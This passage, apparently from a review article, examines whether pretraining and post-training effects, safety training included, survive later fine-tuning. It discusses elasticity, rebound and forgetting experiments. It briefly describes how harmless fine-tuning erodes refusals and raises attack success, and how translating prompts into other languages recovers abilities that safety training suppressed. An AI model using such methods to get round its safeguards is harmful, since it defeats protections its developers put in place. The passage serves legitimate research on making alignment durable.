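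Skills are more uneven. Mathematics often improves in post-training, while the ability to work across languages can decline badly in later fine-tuning. A model can also keep a skill while its confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, becomes a less reliable guide to whether that answer is right. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and one billion weights on nine data mixtures, then gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning. For each of 20 benchmarks, they checked whether the mixtures that produced the best scores before fine-tuning still did so afterwards, and they did the same for confidence.

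A correlation of 1 would mean that the differences between mixtures carried over perfectly, 0 would mean that they didn't carry over at all, and a negative value would mean that they tended to reverse.

| Average correlation before and after fine-tuning | 240 million weights | One billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Confidence | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Differences in accuracy carried over through fine-tuning better in the larger models than in the smaller ones, but differences in confidence carried over worse. On some benchmarks, the correlation for confidence was negative, so the pretraining mixtures that had made a model relatively confident tended to leave it relatively unsure after fine-tuning. This is evidence against survival, since fine-tuning reversed a pattern set in pretraining.

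Each correlation uses only nine mixtures, so a single value is fairly certain to differ from zero only if it is above about 0.67 or below about -0.67. The averages are more reliable. But Fan and colleagues measured whether differences between models survive, and the correlation could be high even if every model had lost the same amount of skill.

The evidence on values conflicts. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a finished Llama assistant with 8 billion weights on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good results. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%.

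The advantage nearly vanished with further training on unrelated instructions. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000, when the difference was no longer significant. The second model improved without any new material on animals, so the test probably also measures general skill at answering questions. The advantage from the documents faded even though they had contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

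One effect did remain significant after instruction training. Documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards people than documents about urban density did. In a separate experiment, supervised training greatly reduced the concern for animals, while reinforcement learning left it largely intact. This is consistent with other evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

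Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they added their documents to a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before any post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used far less data, about 5 million relevant tokens compared with 500 million to 5.5 billion. For values, then, whether a stage is called "pretraining" or "midtraining" doesn't predict how long its effects will last. The effects of a small set of documents placed just before further training can wear off as quickly as those of post-training.

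## Timing or amount: why pretraining might hold more firmly

Pretraining comes before post-training and is thousands of times larger, so we can't tell from its durability which of these differences matters. If amount matters, a post-training stage as large as pretraining should last about as well, whereas if timing matters, even a small dataset should last when the model is trained on it early enough. In the projection theory of linear models, forgetting depends on how the tasks overlap, so the theory doesn't support either explanation.

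The answer affects what developers should do. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep refusing dangerous requests after customers fine-tune it. It could collect far more post-training data or move some of the data it already has into pretraining.

### Elasticity and dataset size

The main argument for amount comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They propose that language models have elasticity, a tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour during further fine-tuning. They formally define a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than post-training did, can bring it back to within a fixed distance of where it started. Elasticity has two parts: resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a post-trained model's tendency to return to it. They expect rebound to be faster the further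 post-training has moved the model.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing files. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a compressor can store that token in −log₂ p bits. This is the token's training loss measured in bits, so better prediction makes the compressed files smaller.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Draw each dataset as a tree. Ji and colleagues assume that all text consists of 0s and 1s, so every reply is a path through a branching tree. The weight of a branch is the share of replies that follow it.
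2. Cut the tree off at some depth. A model with a limited number of weights can represent only the top layers, and a larger model can represent more of them.
3. Pool the pretraining data, the alignment data (examples of the behaviour that post-training teaches) and the later fine-tuning data.
4. Add slightly more fine-tuning data to the pool, and calculate how quickly the compression of the other two datasets changes.

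Pooling takes an average weighted by size. If the three datasets have sizes n₁, n₂ and n₃, and a branch has shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ in them, then:

pooled share = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

The theorem covers the case in which n₁ is much larger than n₂, and n₂ is much larger than n₃:

rate of change for alignment data ≈ constant × (n₁/n₂) × rate of change for pretraining data

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer one stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the loss of fit to each dataset is inversely proportional to its size. With 5,000 tokens of pretraining for each token of post-training, roughly the ratio for OLMo 2, the fit to the alignment data would change 5,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor.

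The constant could matter a lot. The proof assumes that branch weights follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few branches are far heavier than the rest. The parameter α sets how quickly very heavy branches become rare, and the constant is 1/α². If α is 10, the ratio of 5,000 shrinks to 50. Ji and colleagues did not measure α in real text, and they call the choice of distribution the main limitation of their theory.

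### What pooling leaves out

A more basic problem is that the theorem does not account for training order. It treats all three datasets as compressed together, as if the model had seen them shuffled together.

Suppose the answer to a certain question is "no" 10% of the time in the pretraining text and 90% of the time in the alignment data, and there is 100 times as much pretraining text as alignment data. The pooled model answers "no" about 10.8% of the time, whereas a real assistant just post-trained on those answers would say "no" close to 90% of the time. Post-training has barely any effect in the pooled model, so the theorem can't describe how an assistant loses what post-training taught it. Pooling would be a fair description if every stage replayed all the earlier data in proportion, but then there would be little forgetting to explain.

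The theorem's direction is also doubtful. It concerns a "normalised compression rate", which Ji and colleagues define as a constant minus the compression rate (compressed length divided by original length). A higher normalised rate therefore means better compression. In the theorem, this rate rises for both datasets. Ji and colleagues interpret the rise as damage because they describe a smaller normalised rate as better, which contradicts their own formula.

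For the alignment data, the formula may well be right. If we add neutral text, half "yes" and half "no", to the same example in the same quantity as the alignment data, the pooled model's share of "no" rises from 10.8% to 11.2%, closer to the alignment data. This happens because the neutral text dilutes the pretraining text, which had kept the share low. The intuition about springs could still be correct, but the theorem doesn't establish it, so it needs experimental support.

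### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, on each of three datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and safe replies to risky requests (BeaverTails). They saved a version of the model after each third of the data and had every version answer the same held-out prompts. Then they trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, which they call forward alignment, and later versions on earlier versions' answers, which they call inverse alignment.

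The training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons. The table gives two of the larger gaps and two of the smallest.

| Data and model | Versions compared | Inverse loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama3-8B | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Alpaca, Llama2-7B | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| BeaverTails, Llama2-13B | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama2-7B | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

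A gap of 0.0002 means little by itself, and Ji and colleagues report a single loss per comparison, without error bars. Still, 27 results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, even though many of them share a model version.

It is unclear what the pattern has to do with pretraining, because all three versions had already had some fine-tuning and none of the comparisons used the pretrained model itself. Going back from version 3 to version 2 means relearning answers the model gave a short time earlier, which is probably easy regardless of the model's earlier training. Earlier versions might also write more predictable answers, which would lower the loss of any model trained on them. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would have tested this.

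To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe replies. Scores for models with more positive training started higher, fell faster and ended lower. The fall then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound and the slow phase to resistance, since by then the model is near its pretrained behaviour again.

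A model that strongly favours positive reviews changes faster at first simply because it makes larger errors on negative ones, which produce larger gradients. It is harder to explain why it should end up lower than a model with less positive training. The spring analogy doesn't explain this well either, because if a larger dataset acts as a stiffer spring, training on 10,000 positive reviews should hold more firmly than training on 1,000.

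The second round of training also pushed directly against the first, so recency would explain a fall too. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the models again moved towards the newer data. Evidence for a pull towards pretraining would have to come from fine-tuning data that don't directly train the model to change in that direction.

The best evidence for amount comes from varying the pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and found a faster initial fall after more pretraining. The initial fall was also faster in larger models when they compared versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. However, in their work on overtraining, Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. A more sensitive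 model would also fall faster, even if nothing pulled it back.

These experiments scored sentiment and safety, and none measured how well the models still fitted their pretraining data. The claim that loss of fit is inversely proportional to dataset size therefore remains untested. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test elasticity systematically across the whole course of pretraining and alignment because of cost, and that they don't know how much data it takes for elasticity to appear.

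### Rebound without a large dataset

Researchers have since used elasticity to explain their own results, but Tice and colleagues looked for it in models whose pretraining text about AI differed and didn't find it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) proposes an explanation of rebound that doesn't involve the size of the pretraining data.

They calculate how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability that a model gives an aligned reply, meaning a safe one or whatever else the developer wants. The change has two parts. The driving force depends on the new data, and the rebound force depends on the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, where training on one token affects only that token:

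rebound force = −(P₊ × C₊) + (P₋ × C₋)

P₊ is the probability of an aligned reply, and P₋ is the probability of any other. C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated each kind of reply is by adding up the squared probabilities of its possible next tokens. C₊ for the first word is 1 if aligned replies always begin with the same word, and 0.1 if they begin with any of ten words equally often.

Suppose a model gives a safe reply 90% of the time and its unsafe replies begin in ten equally likely ways. If its safe replies always begin the same way, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the safe replies also begin in ten equally likely ways, the force is only −0.08. Under this theory, a narrow habit is easier to undo than a varied one, regardless of how much data the model learned it from.

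Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safety examples, ranging from a fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca's general instructions, which have little to do with safety. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. So variety matters as well as amount and timing, and pretraining data are far more varied than most post-training data.

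Huang and colleagues also found that rebound works in both directions. A model they had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless replies. When they brought models back to roughly their original scores and then repeated the first training, those with a longer first round relearned faster. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain this difference, since, judging by their scores, the models had all gone back equally far. The researchers present these results only as consistent with their theory, because they couldn't measure the two forces directly in models this large.

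Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked instead which fine-tuning examples cause reversion. From 15,000 harmless instructions, they compared training on the 20% with the largest gradients to training on the 20% whose gradients were closest to the median size. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they used KL divergence to measure how far each fine-tuned model was from both the assistant and the pretrained model.

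| Model and examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from original assistant | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Training on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and easier to attack. Many of these examples asked for a short answer, such as a category label, where the assistant would normally have written several sentences. The gradients from these examples also pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights, but only in parts of the last layer. The correlations there were between 0.18 and 0.41, and Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

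This is evidence of reversion, but it doesn't explain why reversion happens. Bach and colleagues interpret it as the elastic pull of a huge pretraining dataset, but they didn't vary pretraining dataset size. Short answers may simply resemble pretraining text more than an assistant's long replies do. In that case the fine-tuning data would bring back the old behaviour, as in the three-weight example.

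### Moving the same data earlier

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* describes an experiment that separates timing from amount by keeping the amount fixed. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, post-trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about music, and then fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens of chemistry. In other runs, they replaced the music or the chemistry with instructions. They also pretrained models with a billion weights on about 20 billion tokens.

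Early exposure here means mixing some of the music text into pretraining. In a first experiment, the researchers varied the share from none to all, then post-trained every model on music until it stopped improving. Right after post-training, the models were about equally good at music. After the chemistry stage, those that had seen more music during pretraining were better at music. A developer who tested the models only before the chemistry stage would have missed this benefit. But these models had also seen more music in total, so the amount rather than the timing could explain the result.

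In the second experiment, every model was trained on each music token exactly once. The researchers put part of the music into pretraining and kept the rest for post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

The range ran from putting all the music in post-training to making it part of pretraining, with no post-training stage left. The experiment comes close to the fair test of unequal loss that studies of facts lacked, because the material, the amount of practice and the later fine-tuning were the same throughout. The music lasted better as pretraining data, and the amount of practice can't explain the difference.

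The researchers conclude that the best split is between the two extremes. But they also report that retention kept improving as the share in pretraining rose, so a middle split is presumably best only for a developer who also cares about performance before fine-tuning.

The benefit mostly held up in wider tests. In models with 135 million weights, early exposure gave a better balance between keeping the old skill and learning the new one in all four combinations of data. In models with a billion weights, it made no noticeable difference when the post-training data were FLAN, an older collection of instructions, but it did help with Tulu 3, a newer and more varied one. The 7-billion-weight assistant's better memory for familiar examples also fits this pattern. Differences in how easy the examples were don't fully explain that result, because among examples the assistant handled equally well,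 it forgot the familiar ones only about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, and the models saw the post-training data at most once during pretraining. Whether early exposure protects a skill against later reinforcement learning is still unknown.

### Why late learning may borrow shared features

The same researchers explain the result with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of a feature is the product of two weights, a × b. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If both weights are zero, neither can change, so a feature that is absent after pretraining stays absent through post-training. A one-layer linear model doesn't have this problem, because a weight that starts at zero can still change.

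In a simplified case, the model's output is the sum of the strengths of its active features. Ordinary text activates one feature, and the correct output is 1. Music activates the same feature plus a specialised one that ordinary text never activates, and the correct output is 2.

| Stage | Shared and specialised strengths, no early exposure | Shared and specialised strengths, with early exposure |
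|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After post-training on music | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary text | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Final output for music (should be 2) | 1 | 2 |

Both models get music exactly right after post-training. But the model without early exposure can only do this by doubling the shared feature, and the next stage of training, which uses that feature for something else, sets it back to 1. The musical skill of the model with early exposure is stored in a feature that fine-tuning on ordinary text can't change.

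Linear networks learn strong features first. A feature's strength in mixed data is its strength in the music data multiplied by music's share of the mixture, so a sufficiently strong feature can be learned even when music is a small part of pretraining.

The formal theorem is less convincing than this example. It gives each feature its own target, so one feature can't stand in for another as the shared one does here. Two of its assumptions also conflict. The first requires the specialised features to be stronger in the mixed data than the shared features on which the tasks disagree. The second implies that those shared features are more than twice as strong as the specialised ones in the post-training data, so no mixture can satisfy the first. The central step, that a feature of zero strength stays at zero, doesn't depend on either assumption.

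In real networks, features are rarely at exactly zero, and new ones can form during post-training. The theory is most plausible as a claim about speed: changing an existing feature is quicker than building a new one, so a short post-training stage mostly changes existing features. The theory also implies that the skill loses its protection if later fine-tuning uses the specialised feature too.

### When the earliest start is not the best

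In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers who want a safe model should add safety data from the first step of pretraining. They used models of 1.7 billion weights, pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and dangerous requests paired with refusals. In one version they also inserted a special marker into harmful text. They introduced the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never, and trained the models only on safe text until then.

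With ordinary sampling, the safest models before later fine-tuning were those that started at 20% or 60%. After instruction training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at around 20% gave the best protection. Starting at 0% was best only with a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harm marker. This method depends on a close association between the marker and harmful text, which longer training probably strengthens.

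The design doesn't separate timing from amount, because an earlier start also means more safety data. Models that started at 60% had only 240 billion tokens of training in which safety data could appear, compared with 600 billion for those that started at 0%. But Sam and colleagues point out that starting at 0% didn't always work best, as it should have if only the amount mattered. They suggest that safety training may go deeper once a model already has a stable grasp of language, though they haven't tested this explanation.

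A much smaller experiment kept the total almost constant and changed only the order. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on short invented profiles that were supposed to follow rules, such as that anyone called Bob must be a builder. For some models, 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout pretraining, while for others the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on profiles that followed the rules.

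After fine-tuning, both groups of models almost never broke a rule when writing freely. But when a prompt directly triggered a rule, the models that had seen mostly correct profiles early on gave less probability to wrong answers. A recency effect would have produced the opposite result, because those models had seen mostly wrong profiles just before fine-tuning. The experiment had no third stage, so it measured how thoroughly the fine-tuning worked but not how long its effects lasted.

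Bruijns and colleagues also trained models on two conflicting tasks, copying either the first or the last symbol of a string. Some models saw an even mixture throughout, while others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mixture. The researchers then trained the models to refuse one task. The models that had seen an even mixture throughout also began refusing the other task, while the rest hardly did.

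The reason seems to be where the skills sit in the network. The researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, with its average value. In models that had begun with the uneven mixture, accuracy at copying the first symbol fell to 2%, but accuracy at copying the last stayed at 99%. In models trained on an even mixture, accuracy fell to 52% for the first symbol and 43% for the last, so both skills relied on that layer. The comparison includes only the 22 of 100 even-mixture models that had learned both tasks well.

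If large models behave the same way, skills learned at different times may end up in more separate parts of the network. Later training could then remove one skill and leave the other intact. This would help explain how fine-tuning can remove post-trained behaviour without much harm to pretrained skills. But Bruijns and colleagues studied two-layer networks that copy symbols, which are far simpler than a chatbot, and they say they don't know whether the effect appears in larger models.

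Early exposure is also limited by how often the data must be repeated. To make up 1% of a pretraining run of 200 billion tokens, a company with 300 million tokens of its own data would have to repeat them about seven times. With 3 million tokens, it would have to repeat them nearly 700 times, and the model may end up memorising the documents instead of learning anything general from them. A company with so little data might do better to add it only near the end of pretraining.

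### Early, or just well mixed?

Amount can't be the whole explanation, because models retained the same music text better when the researchers moved it into pretraining. But that experiment didn't isolate timing either. The researchers mixed the music text into the pretraining web text, so the models trained on it both earlier and alongside other material. Music made up at most about 3% of the pretraining data, compared with 100% in post-training.

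Learning material alongside other text could matter more than when the model learns it. When a model learns music among web pages, training on the web text soon corrects any change that helps with music but makes the model worse at ordinary text, as concurrent practice would have done in the addition experiment. The model keeps a way of handling music that is compatible with everything else, so later fine-tuning on ordinary material is less likely to disturb it.

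Early exposure also gives no protection by itself. The HUBBLE models did not retain passages that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining, even though those passages were well mixed into the data. Music that is spread across pretraining keeps appearing until the end, so its "early exposure" might equally be called "continued exposure". However, learning a subject differs from memorising a passage, and may last longer.

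One result from the early-exposure experiments counts against mixing as the full explanation. In the billion-weight models, making web text 1% or 10% of the post-training data did little to preserve musical skill through later fine-tuning, while early exposure did help. But even with 10% web text, the music was far less diluted than in pretraining, and smaller models did benefit from only 1%.

The stages also differ in ways other than timing and amount. Each has its own learning-rate schedule, so moving data to another stage also changes how large a step the model takes on it. Moving the music also shortened post-training, so the next stage had less specialised training to undo. In real chatbots, the variety of pretraining data and its resemblance to customers' fine-tuning data could both help pretraining persist, regardless of its amount or timing.

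A fairly simple experiment could separate timing from mixing. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers could post-train a model on music mixed into web text at 3% of the stream, keeping the learning rate and the number of music tokens the same as in early exposure. If the music lasts as well as it does with early exposure, the benefit comes from mixing. If it doesn't, the timing of the model's first encounter with the material matters too.

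## Spurious forgetting: losing access without losing knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer may have lost the relevant knowledge, or it may retain the knowledge but fail to produce it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, define spurious forgetting as a drop in performance when the underlying knowledge survives. They attribute the drop to a loss of task alignment, which is a model's ability to apply its knowledge to a given task format. For example, a model might complete a biography with the right birth date but give the wrong date when asked for it directly.

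Task alignment is unrelated to alignment with human values. A model that answers dangerous questions fluently has good task alignment on those questions, even if its developers would prefer that it refuse.

### What counts as spurious forgetting

The formal definition uses three sets of training data. A is the old task, B is the new one, and A′ is a further set that shares no knowledge with either. The model trains on A, then B, then A′. Its forgetting of A is spurious if both of these hold:

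loss on A after training on B ≫ loss on A before training on B

loss on A after training on B and then A′ = loss on A before training on B

Since A′ contains none of the knowledge in A, training on A′ can't reteach that knowledge. If that training restores performance on A, the knowledge must have survived training on B.

Real experiments are unlikely to meet the second condition exactly, so researchers look for a nearly complete recovery. A failed recovery doesn't prove erasure, because a different set of examples A′ might restore the old task. Erasure means that the weights no longer hold the information, so the model should relearn it no faster than a model that never had it.

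Unlearning methods are meant to erase knowledge but may only hide it. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made image classifiers unlearn one class and compared them with ten classifiers retrained from scratch without it. One popular method cut accuracy on the unwanted class to 0% and kept 99% accuracy on the others. Yet the classifier's internal representations of the unwanted class had a similarity of only 0.52 to those of the retrained classifiers. A perfect match would score 1, and another retrained classifier scored 0.80. The paper also reports that leftover representations can make the class quicker to relearn. Low similarity doesn't prove that knowledge remains, because damage to the classifier also lowers it. The method with the lowest score, 0.02, had also ruined accuracy on the other classes.

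Zheng and colleagues summarise their idea as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge". This is a slogan, and it would be wrong as a literal sum. If the two added up, a model that knew how to answer questions but had no facts would still earn partial credit, when in practice it would have to guess. Performance requires both, so a product would describe it better, but nobody has defined units for either.

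### The biography experiment

To control exactly what a model knew, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people and gave each a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then trained a small language model from scratch in three stages:

1. It read biographies of 100,000 of these people, five for each person, with the same facts in different words.
2. It learned to answer questions such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" about people from that group (50,000 of them, according to the paper's appendix). They call this Task 0. It taught the model how to answer but no new facts.
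3. It learned to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people. In this stage, Task 1, the model had to pick up the facts from the questions and answers themselves.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of Task 1. At 48 questions per step, the model had trained on only 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions by then. Accuracy later rose slowly to about 20%.

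Zheng and colleagues doubted that so little training could wipe out facts about so many people. They took versions of the model saved throughout training, retrained each for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy after this retraining stayed near 100% through the 150 steps of the collapse and was still 96% at the end of Task 1.

The facts were random, so learning one person's birthday didn't help a model guess anyone else's. A model that had lost the facts would have a 1 in 300 chance of guessing a university and a 1 in 67,200 chance of guessing a birthday. This is strong evidence that nearly all the facts survived.

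The falling curve shows the probability of the right first token, while the recovery curve shows how often the whole answer was right. Whole-answer accuracy at the end of Task 1 was 11% without retraining, compared with 96% after retraining, so the gap is just as striking when both are measured the same way.

More importantly, the retraining was brief only in that it was a single pass. If Task 0 covered 50,000 people, the half used for retraining contained about 150,000 questions, more than all of Task 1. The experiment shows that the old facts were still in the model, but not that a handful of examples would bring them back.

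"Task format" is also an odd description of what the model lost, because Task 1 used the same questions in the same words, and the model learned to answer them almost perfectly for the new people. It could still answer questions, but it could no longer get from a question to the older facts. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the ways of answering that the model learned in the two tasks. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace a similar collapse to a shift that all the old facts undergo together.

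The collapse doesn't seem to come from overly large updates at the start of training, because it still happened with a learning rate ten times lower, though after about 1,000 steps instead of 200. It was much weaker when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, presumably because the model could learn about so few people without changing its weights much.

Some of Zheng and colleagues' results for real assistants also look like lost access. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics at a fairly high learning rate, its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 84% to 9%. A model that knew nothing could get about half of these right by guessing, so lost knowledge can't explain the 9% score. Most replies probably no longer contained an answer in the form the scoring software expected. At a quarter of that learning rate, accuracy was 79%.

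### The angles between weight changes

To find where in the network the damage happened, Zheng and colleagues compared the weight changes from different stages of training. For each weight matrix, they found the main directions of change in each stage, then measured the average angle between one stage's directions and the space spanned by the other's. An angle near 0 degrees means both stages changed the weights within the same space, and an angle near 90 degrees means their changes barely overlapped.

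Training on Task 0 changed the weights in nearly the same space as pretraining, except in the input embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. During the first 150 steps of Task 1, the changes stayed close to the space of Task 0. They then moved into a very different space, especially in the bottom layers, nearest the input. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first 150 steps undid the task alignment from Task 0 and that the later steps built a different one.

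Two changes in the same space can point in the same or opposite directions, so a small angle alone doesn't show that one change undid the other. The evidence that it did comes from a map of the loss, where the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions at the start of Task 1. Learning the new task should then damage the old one, according to the gradient-overlap rule.

Small angles are also likely to occur by chance when the spaces are large. This model's features have 768 dimensions, and a random direction in 768 dimensions makes an angle of only about 17 degrees with a 700-dimensional subspace. Part of the apparent overlap with pretraining could therefore arise because pretraining changed many directions.

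### What the theorem assumes

Zheng and colleagues support this account with a theorem about a simplified network of L linear layers, in which each layer adds something to its input X:

output of a layer = X + WX

They make three assumptions. Every weight matrix W has size at most δ, and training changes it by ΔW, whose size is at most ε, where δ and ε are both small. The third assumption is that WᵀΔW = 0, so the change affects the output only in directions at right angles to those the layer already writes to.

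Under these assumptions, they prove that training moves each layer's features along their principal direction (the one in which they vary most) by an amount of order δ + ε at most. They take this to mean that training pushes the features sideways and leaves the knowledge recoverable. They also limit the total shift in the network's output:

total shift ≤ L × ε × (1 + δ)^(L−1) × size of the input

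The first result is weaker than it sounds, and it provides little evidence about whether knowledge survives. A weight change of size ε can't move a layer's output by more than ε times the size of its input, so the output moves by at most order ε in any direction, whether or not the change is orthogonal to the old weights.

The assumption doesn't quite match the measurements either. It is about the angle between a weight change and the existing weights, but Zheng and colleagues measured the angles between weight changes from different stages. The near-orthogonal changes also came mostly after the 150 steps in which accuracy collapsed.

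The limit on the total shift is more useful, because it grows with the number of layers that training changes. With 12 layers, a δ of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the output can shift by at most about 34% of the size of the input. If training changes only six of the layers, whichever six they are, the limit is about half that. Zheng and colleagues chose to protect the bottom layers because they had found that the changes there were closest to orthogonal.

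### Freezing the bottom layers

Their remedy is to freeze the input embeddings and the bottom few layers during Task 1. The table compares this remedy with other methods by accuracy at the end of Task 1.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13% | 99.9% |
| Replay of self-generated examples | 19% | 99.9% |
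| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 23% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 77% | 99.9% |

Freezing did best among the methods that use no old data. Elastic weight consolidation performed poorly because it did not assign high importance to the bottom layers. Self-generated replay, which had worked well for Marek and colleagues, failed here because fewer than a fifth of the examples the model generated were valid and distinct and matched real old data.

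The improvement from 11% to 44% suggests that changes in the bottom layers cause much of the problem. But 96% of the old answers were recoverable after ordinary fine-tuning, so even with the bottom layers frozen, the model gave fewer than half of the old answers it probably still stored.

Freezing also makes it harder to learn anything unfamiliar. In a test where an assistant was trained on ten batches of new facts in turn, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing three layers from the start lowered it to 54%.

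### Older evidence of hidden memories

Psychologists drew a similar distinction long before language models existed. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), measured forgetting by how much time people saved when they relearned something:

savings = 1 − (time to relearn an old list / time to learn a new one)

If a new list takes 100 seconds to learn and an old one takes 66 seconds to relearn, the savings are 34%, which is roughly what Ebbinghaus found after a day. According to SuperMemo, a company that sells learning software, his savings were 58% after 20 minutes and 21% after 31 days. People can therefore retain something of a list they can no longer recite.

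Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished between memories that are available, meaning still stored, and those that are accessible, meaning a person can retrieve them at that moment. They played lists of words to 929 high-school students, naming a category before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Some students then recalled the words unaided, while others got the category names as cues.

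The cues helped most with a list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students given the cues recalled 19.8 more words on average than students without them, an improvement of 126%. Guessing can't explain this gain, since people asked to name a member of a category give the listed word only about 5% to 8% of the time, which would yield fewer than four of the 48 words. When the students who had no cues got them in a second test, they also remembered more on all but one of the nine lists.

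Neural networks can also recover items they are not retrained on. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings and then five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the first 100. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened with only ten. Each connection had a slow weight that held long-term knowledge and a fast weight that soon decayed. The fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage, and as they faded, the network recovered the five new pairs.

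Hinton and Plaut explain the recovery geometrically. Random input strings of 0s and 1s usually have several 1s in the same places, so a disturbance that makes the output for one string too high tends to do the same for others. Correcting one output then partly corrects the rest. If the inputs average zero, random ones hardly overlap in a large network, and the benefit for each pair left out of retraining shrinks.

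Researchers have also looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes to read an old task's answers from a network's internal activations. Palit and colleagues note that probes often recover tasks that the network's outputs no longer solve. But probing can also reveal real damage. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Wu and colleagues probed the language model BERT layer by layer and found catastrophic forgetting in its middle and upper layers.

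For language models, the closest thing to a cue is a different prompt. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposed that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases it towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. If so, a prompt unlike those data should bring back older abilities. Most fine-tuning data are in English, so the researchers translated their prompts into other languages. This recovered some abilities that fine-tuning had seemed to remove, including some that safety training was meant to suppress. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so the fine-tuned model must still have had these abilities.

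### When retraining reveals and when it teaches

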